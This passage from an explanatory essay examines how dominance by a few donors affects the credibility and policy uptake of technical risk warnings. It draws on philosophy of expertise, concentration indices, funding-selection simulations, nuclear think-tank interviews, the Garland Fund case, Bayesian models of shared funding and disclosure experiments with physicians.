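# How concentrated donor funding affects the credibility of technical risk advocacy

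## What does it mean for a few donors to dominate a field that warns of risks?

Risk advocacy is the organised effort to persuade governments to act on a danger whose assessment needs technical expertise. Campaigners against smoking, nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered pandemics and unsafe artificial intelligence have all practised it. They need money to pay the scientists who measure the danger and the staff who warn legislators about it. In several of these fields, a handful of foundations or wealthy individuals have supplied much of that money, and critics have treated this as a reason to believe the warnings less. Whether legislators and officials do believe them less is a separate, empirical question.

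A legislator can rarely check a technical warning directly. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster, 2013), a guide for the Australian parliament, describes the problem as deciding who to believe without being able to judge what to believe. The volume of legislation makes this harder. The Australian House of Representatives considered fewer than 30 pieces of legislation a year in its first five years and an average of 220 a year between 2008 and 2012, on subjects as different as greenhouse gas storage and nuclear terrorism. Members of the US Congress turn first to their own staff and support agencies. They also draw on universities, think tanks, nonprofits, lobbyists and the National Academies, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Many of these outside advisers depend on grants, so the question of who funds them comes up early.

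In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence that outsiders can use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other ratings of expertise, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. He thought track records might be the best evidence, but they are the hardest to get when the warning concerns a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Outsiders then have to rely more on agreement and interests, both of which depend partly on money.

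Concentrated funding can weaken a warning even when the donor is honest and has nothing to gain, because it makes agreement among experts harder to interpret. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers copy his every opinion. A thousand such followers add nothing to what the guru has already said. For a second expert's agreement to count, she must be more likely to accept the claim if it is true than if it is false, given that the first expert already accepts it. If twenty institutes share one funder and all reach the same alarming conclusion, they may have reached it independently, or the donor may have picked institutes that already leaned that way. A legislator cannot easily tell which. The philosopher David Coady, whom Thomas and Buckmaster discuss, disagrees with part of this reasoning. He points out that climate measurement needs large teams working together, and that a consensus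 can deserve more confidence because it comes from teamwork.

### Credibility, influence and uptake

Credibility is the degree to which an audience sees a source as both competent and honest. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* likewise says that an audience must see both expertise and a motive to be sincere. Bhatti and Wald (2026), in *There is not one public*, divide the honesty component into integrity and goodwill. Funding mostly affects perceived honesty, because a grant can make listeners question a toxicologist's motives for speaking without making her any worse at toxicology.

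Whether people use evidence depends on more than whether they believe it. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that users need to see information as salient, credible and legitimate. Salience is relevance to a decision the user faces. Credibility, in their narrower sense, is scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Legitimacy is the fairness of the process, including who took part and whose concerns counted. A 2003 follow-up, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, argued that efforts to put science to use work better when they raise all three together.

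Evidence can meet two of these criteria and still fail the third. In Cash and colleagues' account, the Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience, because governments in the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, participants from developing countries questioned its legitimacy because so few of their scientists took part. Audiences can also judge the same evidence differently. A state geological survey may satisfy state officials but not the landowners above the aquifer, who think the geologists do not know local conditions.

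A dominant donor can lower the credibility and legitimacy of a field's warnings while raising their salience, and theory alone does not settle which effect is larger. Cash and colleagues note that people who cannot evaluate evidence themselves judge its credibility "by proxy", and discount it if they think interests determined the result. Legitimacy can suffer even if the findings are accurate and the donor is disinterested, because a legislator may still object that one family chose which dangers the experts would study. The same donor can raise salience by paying for staff who get a readable brief to the right office at the right time. Readability and timing matter to many legislators. *Opportunities to improve policy dissemination by tailoring communication materials* used 2012 data on 862 US state legislators and found that 61 percent gave high priority to research being unbiased, 61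 percent to its being understandable, and 58 percent to its being available when they had to decide.

Uptake is the use of a finding in a law, rule, official report or government decision. Because it is documented, it is easier to study than influence, which is broader and includes changes in how policymakers think. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* separates concrete use of research, where findings directly shape a particular decision, from conceptual use, where a policy network gradually absorbs ideas. A foundation might work on conceptual influence for a decade without being able to trace a statute to its work.

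Policymakers can also use research without much trust in its source. Congressional offices sometimes look for science after they have settled on a position. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary of research on congressional staff, reports that 76 percent named perceived bias in sources as a barrier when they were working out a position from scratch, and 71 percent did when they wanted support for one they already held. Staff evidently worry about suspect sources even in the second case, perhaps because an opponent can use a bad source against the office that cited it. Access is also a poor guide to trust. LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* uses testimony at hearings to track the growing influence of six large think tanks. An invitation to testify shows that somebody on the committee found the witness useful, but members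 of the other party may not believe the testimony.

Policy can also stall when experts accept the evidence. *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough* traces how the World Health Organization considered two schemes for giving children preventive malaria drugs. Technically good evidence did not secure universal agreement or uptake, even inside a highly technocratic body. Andrews, Walter and Atad (2026), in *Should We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility*, experimentally varied whether people learned a source's position before or after its qualifications, and concluded that credibility cues help in some circumstances but not in others. A field can lose either credibility or influence and keep the other, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

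### Measuring concentration

Funding concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from one or a few donors. The simplest measure is the largest donor's share of the total, but it ignores how the rest is divided. For example, two foundations might each give half the money in one field, while in another, one foundation gives half and fifty donors give 1 percent each. The largest share is 50 percent in both fields, but a grantee in the second has many more potential funders.

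The Herfindahl index captures the difference. It is the sum of the squared shares of all funders, and it runs from near 0, for many small funders, to 1, for a single funder:

- Two equal donors: 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
- One large donor and fifty small ones: 0.5² + (50 × 0.01²) = 0.255.

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same figure, which is two in the first field and about four in the second.

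The measure comes from economics. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024), in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, applies it to competition between firms, using percentages instead of fractions, so the scale ends at 10,000. A market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent scores 2,600, and the department generally considers anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. That threshold, 0.18 on the smaller scale, was made for mergers, and there is no particular reason to think that a policymaker's trust changes at the same level of concentration. Under the department's *Guideline 1*, officials may also look at the merged firm's share by itself, and this practice of using two measures does carry over to donors.

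Any such figure depends on who counts as one donor. *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016) illustrates this with income streams. An organisation that receives $1, $49 and $50 from three streams scores 0.490, and one that receives $25, $25 and $50 scores 0.375. If the first two streams in each are merged, both organisations score 0.50. With donors, the more serious mistake may be counting one donor as several. Five funders with 20 percent each give an index of 0.20, but if three of them are passing on money from the same family, the true figure is 0.44.

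Grantee dependence is a group's exposure to the loss of its main donor. This exposure depends on whether anyone could replace that donor, which neither the largest share nor the index measures. Narrow funding is common among nonprofits. The Bridgespan Group (2025), a nonprofit consultancy, studied 175 small and midsize US organisations and found that roughly three-quarters drew at least half their income from one category of source, such as government or foundation grants. A category can include many donors, though, so the figure is only weak evidence of reliance on any one of them.

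US tax law has a cruder test. Under the rule for most donation-funded charities, set out in the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, a group must generally receive at least a third of its support from the general public over five years, or pass a looser test that starts at 10 percent. Gifts from any one donor count toward the public share only up to 2 percent of the group's total support. But that limit does not apply to money from government bodies or other public charities unless a donor earmarked it for the recipient, according to Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), so a group can pass while relying heavily on one grant from another charity. The test also measures past support, whereas dependence is about future support. A laboratory that gets 40 percent of its budget from the only donor who cares about its subject is in a weaker position than a think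 tank that gets 70 percent from one of several foundations eager to support it.

### Concentrated, interested and undisclosed money

Complaints about a field's funding tend to combine three claims that can each be true without the others: the field has too few funders, the funders have a stake, and nobody can see who they are.

Funding can be concentrated, interested or undisclosed, and each can occur without the other two. If a retired heiress with no business interests pays for most of the world's research on asteroid impacts and publishes every grant, her funding is only concentrated. Forty manufacturers provide interested funding when they openly pay dues to a trade association that disputes the hazards of their product. A campaign that relies on small gifts from thousands of people and refuses to name any of them has undisclosed funding, though no donor dominates it and perhaps none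 stands to profit.

An interested donor is one who stands to gain or lose money or power from the policy conclusion. Strongly believing in the danger does not make a donor interested, although it may well affect whom they support. The definition includes power because a donor who owns no shares might still gain considerable influence if a new agency hires former grantees.

There is evidence that studies reach different conclusions when their sponsors have a financial interest in the results. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap gives outsiders a reason to ask who funded a study, but it does not prove that anyone distorted a result, since companies may choose to sponsor studies of drugs they already expect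 to do well.

But people can still trust a source that has an obvious interest. For *Surround Sound*, a report by the Public Affairs Council, pollsters asked 173 congressional and federal employees whom they trusted for political information. Eight in ten trusted trade associations, 79 percent trusted think tanks, 61 percent trusted lobbyists, and 59 percent trusted individual businesses, according to Associations Now's *Report: Associations, Think Tanks Have a Leg Up in Advocacy Game* (2019). Trade associations have an obvious stake in policy, so policy staff seem willing to trust a source whose interest they can see. This is weak evidence, though, because the sample is small and the question was about political information in general.

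### Evidence and advocacy

What the money buys also matters. Donors can fund evidence, which includes research, measurement and testing of the danger, or advocacy, which includes campaigns, lobbying, policy staff and public persuasion. If a government pays for the measurements and a foundation for the campaign, a legislator who distrusts the foundation can dismiss the campaign and still accept the measurements. If the foundation pays for both, doubt about one easily spreads to the other.

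The boundary between research and advocacy is less clear to an audience than it is in a budget. *Controversy matters*, a study of how people judge scientists who advocate, describes an earlier experiment in which the public thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when the scientist only reported findings. The impression was stronger when the scientist argued for a solution. Separate budgets may therefore protect the credibility of a field's evidence less than its members hope.

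Fields differ a great deal here. Climate campaigners could point to decades of government-funded science, whereas AI safety groups have often relied on the same donors for their research and their policy work. A comparison across tobacco control, the nuclear freeze (the 1980s campaign to halt the arms race), climate, biosecurity and AI safety has to keep the two kinds of money apart, and it comes down to five points:

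1. **Who paid for the evidence.** Public research money gives a warning some support that does not depend on its campaigners.
2. **Who paid for the advocacy.** The largest donor's share matters here, and so does the chance of replacing that donor.
3. **The donor's stake.** This covers money and power that the donor could gain or lose from the policy, on either side of the dispute.
4. **Disclosure.** What counts is what a policymaker could have known at the time, which may be much less than historians found in the archives later.
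5. **The policy response.** Laws, rules, official reports and decisions show uptake. They do not show trust, and a law that follows a campaign may have had other causes. Better evidence comes from officials who explained why they accepted or rejected a source, and from decisions that changed after the funding came to light.

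## How can a donor shape what a field finds without dictating results?

Donors can tilt a field's findings by choosing whom to fund, even if no researcher changes a result. The cancer-drug studies that Goldman cited may reflect this selection effect. Donors can also influence which tactics groups adopt, which topics analysts avoid, whom institutes hire and which questions anyone asks. The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven, and much of it concerns donors with money or power at stake.

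### Selecting researchers

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017), the fullest account of selection, starts from a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Many expected these drugs to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who had proposed this idea, warned that the drugs could make some irregularities worse. His group tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks.

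Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and chaired a conference the industry organised on how US regulators should evaluate the drugs. His quick measure became the default, even among researchers who took no company money. In 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people.

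Morganroth had held the same views before the companies hired him, so they had no need to corrupt him. A sceptic might still suspect that the money influenced him unconsciously. To set that possibility aside, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding cannot affect what a recipient believes. It adapts a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman and has 20 researchers, who choose between giving a drug and withholding it. Withholding it is the better choice, with a true success rate of 50 percent against 45 percent for the drug. The simulation then runs in rounds:

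1. Each researcher runs trials of the option she currently thinks better. She updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.
2. Researchers measure success in different ways, so one honest method may flatter the drug and another may undersell it. These biases vary at random around the true success rates.
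3. The company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method flatters the drug by more than a set margin. With a margin of three points, she qualifies if her method shows the drug working more than 48 percent of the time.
4. Occasionally a researcher leaves. Her replacement starts with random beliefs but learns a method from someone already in the field, and researchers who run more trials are more likely to be the teacher.

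The fourth step matters most over time. The chance that a newcomer copies a given researcher equals that researcher's share of all the trials in the field. If the 19 remaining researchers run 75 trials each, each has about a 5 percent chance of being copied. If the company pays one of them for another 100 trials, her chance rises to 175 ÷ (175 + 18 × 75), or about 11 percent. The payment therefore produces more favourable data and makes newcomers more likely to adopt the method that generated it.

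Company funding made the researchers less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding lowered their chances further. The funding had no effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company could not favor one method over another.

Adding an independent funder did not necessarily help. In one version, this funder supported anyone who met a threshold of 75 trials, counting trials the company had paid for. A researcher with 60 trials of her own and 20 paid for by the company qualified, while a colleague with 60 of her own and no company money did not. The independent funder therefore amplified the company's choices, and the field became less accurate. When the funder ignored company-paid trials, accuracy improved significantly. A second donor would lower a field's Herfindahl index in both versions, so the index can improve while the selection effect gets worse.

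A simulation like this can show that selection is enough to mislead an honest field, but not how often it does. Its simulated researchers never change their methods, for example, while real ones might if a colleague pointed out a flaw. The result doesn't depend on the company's profit motive, so a foundation that prefers researchers who already think a danger is serious would tilt a field in the same way. If the danger is serious, that tilt would probably help the field reach the right answer sooner. Selection alone therefore doesn't make a conclusion false, and how far to discount for it is a separate problem. A decisive trial ended the error about heart drugs, but no such trial exists for a catastrophe that has not happened.

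### Self-censorship, questions and hiring

Grantees may also leave things out because they know who is paying. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, looked for this in nuclear weapons policy. They started with the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defence think tanks in a 2017 University of Pennsylvania index, which came to 53 institutes because the lists overlapped. They dropped eight, mostly for publishing too little about their funding, and searched the donor lists of the 45 that remained for companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems and governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence.

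Such companies appeared on the donor lists of 58 percent of the think tanks, such governments on 91 percent, and both on 56 percent. Egeland and Pelopidas say that every think tank in the sample had at least one such donor, but these percentages imply that only about 93 percent did. Their broad definition of an interested government covers 39 states, including every member of NATO, so a grant from the Danish foreign ministry counts just as one from Lockheed Martin does. They also usually could not tell whether a donation had reached the people who worked on nuclear policy. A separate tally in Responsible Statecraft (2021) came with a similar warning that it did not prove influence on the think tanks' work.

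In 2020 and 2021, Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four grant managers, who had worked for two governments, a defence contractor and a foundation. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. When asked about avoiding topics that donors or managers would dislike, one answered "all the time". Direct interference was rarer. A senior researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project and blamed pressure from its main funder. Another interviewee had worked at a think tank that closed when its biggest donor, a government that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons, suddenly withdrew.

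The contractor's grant manager admitted having little interest in the research and hoping that recipients would think twice before contradicting the company's interests. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was "the ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future". That threat is strongest against grantees who cannot find other funding.

The analysts disagreed about whether having several donors helps. One thought it increased intellectual freedom, while another complained that donors with conflicting interests reduced every argument to a banal consensus. A third, whose institute had close ties to one main funder, was somewhat reassured that the funder could not easily pull out. A long, binding grant from one donor may therefore leave an analyst freer than a series of short grants from many.

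Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that donors had more influence over who got to speak, and about what, than over anyone's conclusions. One foreign ministry had spent several years supporting advocates of gradual arms control while trying to avoid the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. They also cite historical research on NATO administrators in the 1980s, who removed nuclear winter, the severe cooling that could follow a nuclear war, from the list of subjects worth sponsoring while the science was still unsettled. Even if every study NATO sponsored was sound, governments would still have known less about nuclear winter than they might have.

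Hiring can carry these choices into the next generation. Egeland and Pelopidas suggest that analysts with congenial views are more likely to get jobs and stay in the field, and that many learned the subject at places funded mostly by interested donors. If several institutes recruit from the same few programmes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, for the reason Goldman gave about the guru's followers. But this mechanism has the least direct evidence of those discussed here. The study did not track individual careers, and it left the movement of staff between government, industry and think tanks to later research.

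The study's design also limits what it can show about the other mechanisms. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and some came through referrals from others. Egeland and Pelopidas did not compare these think tanks with ones that had no such donors, or compare an institute's reports before and after a grant. They say the evidence makes their hypothesis plausible but does not prove it. They looked only at donors with a stake in nuclear weapons and left donors who favour disarmament to future research.

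### Channelling a movement

Channelling means steering a movement toward some goals and tactics by choosing which groups get grants. A much-debated case comes from the American civil rights movement, which left unusually detailed archives, though it did not depend on technical evidence in the way risk advocacy does. In 1922 the American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund, began giving away about $1 million that Charles Garland had inherited and initially refused. Its grantees included the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which was then campaigning mainly against lynching and mob violence.

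In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that the fund "captured" the NAACP's agenda and redirected it toward school segregation. She coded the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940. The board gave racial violence more attention than labour, education or voting in every year up to 1931, after which attention to education rose sharply.

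Francis traces the shift to May 1929, when the fund's directors decided to consider only projects that a director or one of their committees sponsored. For years they had responded to applications, and Garland had told them not to use grants to control anyone's policy. A committee now drew up a programme of civil rights lawsuits, and the fund's treasurer, Morris Ernst, pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a plan and a budget. White answered one request for material with a list that began with racial violence, and later he stalled. When he sent a draft along the lines Ernst had suggested, he wrote that he had "no pride of authorship" in it. The directors approved a $100,000 plan by six votes to five. It covered schools, railway cars, juries and housing segregation, but not lynching.

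The NAACP was in a poor position to refuse because, before the Garland Fund, it had never had a foundation grant or a gift of $1,000 or more. The Depression then shrank the grant, and the NAACP's lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, concentrated what remained on schools. The campaign eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against school segregation. Francis acknowledges that the NAACP kept seeking an anti-lynching law, though with fewer resources.

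The legal historian John Fabian Witt disputes this account. In *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (2022), he traces the schools plan to the NAACP's own leaders. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, had applied to the fund in 1924 for money to study unequal schooling in the South. James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader who also sat on the fund's board, argued that better schools would help Black workers take their place in the labour movement, which was the directors' main concern. Witt had earlier suggested that the NAACP co-opted the fund rather than the reverse. In *Ten Arguments in Radical Fund, Part 2* (2025), he says who co-opted whom is less interesting than what changed within the fund's world.

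Witt also points out that the litigation campaign used only 3 percent of the fund's money. This is good evidence against the charge that the directors were preoccupied with courts, but their power over the NAACP depended on the grant's size relative to the NAACP's budget, not the fund's. The letters support Francis on who shaped the 1930 plan, and Witt makes a strong case that education was already one of the NAACP's aims. Both are consistent with the more modest conclusion that the money helped determine which of the NAACP's aims would grow.

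Tax law and foundations' preferences can channel activism even without a forceful treasurer. According to an essay in HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2025), the US tax code later encouraged activists to seek change through the courts. A 2026 contribution to the same forum describes mainstream foundations as favouring gradual change, technical expertise and persuading elites over mass participation. Foundations with those preferences would tend to support policy institutes over protest groups in any field, regardless of which approach suited the danger better.

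### What steady patronage can build

The same grant looks different if the alternative was no campaign at all. Adams (2025), in *The Radical Fund Behind Brown*, treats the fund's money as an investment in the expertise a social movement relies on. It helped pay for the legal blueprint that Nathan Margold wrote for the NAACP, and for the work of Houston, who had trained Thurgood Marshall and other Black lawyers at Howard University. Witt puts the total grant at barely $30,000, yet the NAACP's lawyers kept the campaign going for a quarter of a century. The states that ran segregated schools were not going to pay for this work, and no business stood to profit from it.

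Slow research faces a similar problem. Counting deaths among heart patients cost far more than recording their heartbeats, and the drug companies had little reason to pay for it. A donor willing to wait for results can fund that kind of study, or keep specialists employed between crises, when governments lose interest. Holman and Bruner's simulation also suggests that a donor could help, since the field became more accurate when the independent funder disregarded output that companies had paid for.

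Losing a dominant foundation can leave a field to donors with a stake in its findings. The MacArthur Foundation was one of only two large foundations in nuclear policy when it announced in 2021 that it would stop funding the subject. Egeland and Pelopidas expected its departure to increase the relative influence of arms contractors and governments. But foundation funding can be unreliable. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations withdrew from nuclear security as early as the 1990s because they saw few chances to change policy, and Hewlett and MacArthur later left for lack of measurable progress.

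A dominant donor can also afford to fund its critics, since a few grants to sceptics would take up little of its budget. A former grant manager at the defence ministry of a nuclear-armed state told Egeland and Pelopidas that funding potential critics "is a good option" for anyone who wants to avoid a debate. Whether such grants produce real criticism depends on their terms. Francis recounts that Du Bois favoured block grants that Black organisations could spend independently, and distrusted grants that required them to cooperate with a white philanthropic board. A critic with several years of unconditional money has less reason to worry about offending the donor than one who is waiting for a renewal.

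### Which mechanisms need an interested donor

Some of these practices make sense only for a donor with something to protect. The drug companies that dropped Winkle were protecting sales, and the contractor that hoped for silence was protecting its business. The other mechanisms can operate without such a stake. Selection requires only that the researchers a donor prefers tend to favor a particular conclusion. The Garland Fund's directors were volunteers with no profit to make from school lawsuits, so if they channelled the NAACP, they did it out of conviction. Any large donor also affects which questions researchers pursue and who trains the next generation, simply by funding some things and not others.

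A donor with a financial stake may deliberately encourage self-censorship, but grantees can also censor themselves whenever they can guess what a donor wants to hear and have no other source of money. A foundation with firm beliefs and no investments can have that effect without intending it. A policymaker who checks donors for financial conflicts would therefore identify the drug company and the weapons maker, but would learn nothing about the researchers turned down by a foundation without a financial stake.

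## How far should evidence be discounted for its funding, and how far is it?

A funding objection is the argument that a claim deserves less belief because of who paid for it. A policymaker who cannot see which applicants a donor turned down has to guess how much weight to give the objection. If she discounts the claim too heavily, opponents can dismiss any warning that cost money to produce, but if she discounts it too little, she may mistake one donor's preferences for a scientific consensus.

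### When a funding objection is sound

It is a fallacy to argue that a claim is false because of who funded it. When a chemist at a pesticide company reports that a compound boils at 80 degrees, the company's sales have no bearing on the boiling point. The objection to funding is also much weaker when listeners can check the work themselves. Someone who has rerun a study's analysis on public data learns little more by asking who paid for it.

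Legislators rarely get to do that, and even a specialist cannot see everything that matters in a finished paper. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a post on a health policy blog, mentions three hidden problems in drug research: withheld data, unpublished negative findings and ghostwritten papers. If these problems are more common in company-funded research, readers have good reason to trust it less, even when its visible methods are equally good. But the post warns that a collection of bad cases does not establish how much more common the problems are in that research, or show that other sponsors have no conflicts.

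Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, reviewed 53 articles on sponsorship in medicine. On average, industry-sponsored studies were about 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that benefited the sponsor. Among observational studies, the odds were 22.4 times as high, while the gap in randomised trials was much smaller. This is probably partly because observational researchers have more choices about whom to compare and what to adjust for.

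Economics research from public institutions shows a similar pattern. Barrios and colleagues cite research on quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds on a large scale to stimulate an economy. Papers with a central bank employee as an author reported a peak effect on output of 0.28 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.11 in other papers. Neither this gap nor the one in the cancer-drug studies that Goldman cited proves that the job or the money distorted the results.

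Still, the medical figures suggest the discount should be larger where the method leaves more room for judgement. This is a problem for risk advocacy, which has to rely on models and expert opinion where no decisive trial is possible.

A legislator who discounts a warning because a foundation paid for it should also discount a reassurance that an affected company paid for, and usually by more, because the company stands to lose money. If she ignores every study the foundation supported, she is left with what she believed before she read them, and she has gained no evidence against the danger.

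### Five studies and one donor

A small calculation shows how much a shared donor can matter. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some risk is serious. Studies of the risk are imperfect: each reports "serious" with probability 0.8 if the risk is serious and 0.3 if it is not. Five studies come out, and all five report "serious". If they are independent, she can update her belief in three steps:

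1. **Starting odds.** A 10 percent chance means odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11 to 1.
2. **Strength of the evidence.** Each positive result is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.67, times as likely if the risk is serious. This number is the likelihood ratio. For five independent studies it is 2.67 multiplied by itself five times, or about 135.
3. **New odds.** Multiplying 0.11 by 135 gives odds of about 15 to 1, which is a belief of about 94 percent.

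She then learns that one donor paid for all five, and she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that this donor lets through only positive results. The donor might do so by burying the others or by picking researchers whose methods tend to produce alarming answers. With such a filter in place, she would see five positive studies whether or not the risk was serious. Without one, the studies are as informative as before. If q is the chance of a filter and n is the number of positive studies, the likelihood ratio becomes:

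LR = [q + (1 − q) × 0.8ⁿ] ÷ [q + (1 − q) × 0.3ⁿ]

With q = 0.2 and n = 5, the top line is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.328 = 0.462, and the bottom line is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0024 = 0.202. The ratio is about 2.3. Her odds rise from 0.11 to only 0.25, which is a belief of about 20 percent. The five studies together raise her belief less than one study from a source she fully trusts would.

The drop is so steep because unanimous results suggest filtering. Given her starting belief, five honest studies would all come out positive only about 3.5 percent of the time, whereas filtered studies always would. Seeing five out of five therefore raises her estimate that the donor is filtering from 20 percent to about 88 percent. Her belief in the studies' conclusion peaks at about 23 percent after three positive studies and falls to about 14 percent after ten.

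Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They assumed that witnesses usually choose independently, but that a small share of line-ups are biased, perhaps by accident, so that almost everyone picks the suspect. If 1 percent of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 percent. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to an ancient Jewish law that required a court to acquit a defendant it had unanimously condemned.

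A positive study independent of the donor would multiply the official's odds by the full 2.67, raising her belief from 20 percent to about 40 percent.

The other is a null, a study that does not find a serious risk. Suppose one of the donor's five studies had been a published null. A filter would have stopped it, so the official can conclude that there is none. The four positive studies then count in full, and the null multiplies her odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. The combined ratio is about 14.4, and her belief is about 62 percent. Replacing a positive result with a null therefore triples her belief, although it would lower the belief of someone who never suspected the donor from 94 to 62 percent.

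The result depends heavily on how suspicious she was to begin with:

| Initial suspicion of a filter | Belief after five positive studies |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 5% | 43% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 13% |

Two reasonable officials could therefore read the same five studies and end up at 75 and 20 percent without disagreeing about the science. Much of an argument over funding is about q, which is seldom measured directly. But even the most suspicious official in the table stays above her starting point of 10 percent. In this model, doubts about the donor can make the evidence worthless but can't turn it into evidence of safety.

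The model simplifies by treating the filter as all or nothing. A real donor might only make positive results more likely, in which case they would still carry some information. In one variation that Gunn and colleagues discuss, a faulty test is still slightly informative, and confidence first falls as unanimous results come in, then rises again once there are enough of them. A calculating donor could also pay for a harmless null result as cover, so a single dissenting study does not always rule out a filter.

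The calculation also treats a filter as equally likely whether or not the risk is serious. If donors are more likely to take up dangers that are real, their interest is itself weak evidence of a danger. The official in the example also never reads the studies, and a reader who can judge their methods has more evidence than a count of positive results. The outside study may be less independent than it looks if its researchers used the same data.

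### Experts with opposed biases

Biased advice can still be useful if the advisers lean in different directions. In *A model of expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan analysed a decision-maker who relies on experts. The experts know the truth, but each wants her to do more or less than she would choose if she knew it too. The model belongs to signalling theory, which studies when people can learn from someone who has a reason to mislead them.

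Suppose an official has to set a budget for preventing a pandemic, and two advisers know how likely one is. The first adviser wants to spend somewhat more than the official does, so he has a reason to exaggerate the risk. She knows this and cannot take his estimate at face value. The second adviser has little reason to correct him if they both want to spend more, but a strong reason if the second wants to spend less.

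Krishna and Morgan showed that a single biased expert withholds a substantial amount of information from the official seeking advice. Consulting a second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposing experts, the official does not learn everything if each speaks only once, though she may if they can rebut each other in a longer debate.

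These results depend on conditions that risk debates only partly meet. The experts in the model are perfectly informed, whereas real experts on catastrophic risks are often guessing. The official in the model also knows which way each adviser leans and how far. An adviser who would oppose spending at any level of danger is no use to her, because he would give the same advice whatever he knew. But where the conditions roughly hold, a committee would gain more from one well-informed sceptic than from a sixth institute with the same donor and outlook as the first five.

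### What readers do when they learn who paid

Experiments on funding disclosure started in medicine, where the funder usually has an obvious stake. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American internists to read summaries of invented trials of invented drugs. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, each physician read summaries for three drugs, one each for high blood lipids, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied the trials' rigour and funding. Some summaries mentioned no funder, some named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and some named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

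The physicians could tell strong trials from weak ones, but at any given level of rigour they had less confidence in company-funded trials. According to Barrios and colleagues, they were half as willing to prescribe a drug tested in a company-funded trial as one tested in an NIH-funded trial. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, reports that this troubled Kesselheim's team because the physicians discounted even large, well-designed trials. The team thought a trial's rigour should be "a primary determinant of its credibility". The study's design cannot separate the effect of the company's money from that of the author's personal ties.

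Two European experiments found no clear penalty. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one real summary each, drawn from 75 company-funded trials with results in the drug's favour. The doctors did not know the experiment's purpose. A third saw no funding information, a third saw the funder's name, and a third saw the funder's name and the authors' financial ties. Compared with no funding information, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.2 points higher with the funder's name and 0.4 points lower with both disclosures. Either difference could easily be chance. But the researchers had designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, and their results are compatible with a drop of up to 1.3 points from full disclosure.

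Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, ran a similar test on 395 Dutch psychiatrists, using an invented drug. Disclosing industry funding lowered the study's credibility by only 0.12 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The result had a larger effect, with psychiatrists rating the trial 0.81 points less credible when it showed the new drug beating an established one. They also agreed strongly (8 out of 10 on average) that a drug company can influence study results. Tijdink and colleagues could not explain why this belief had so little effect on how the psychiatrists read a particular study.

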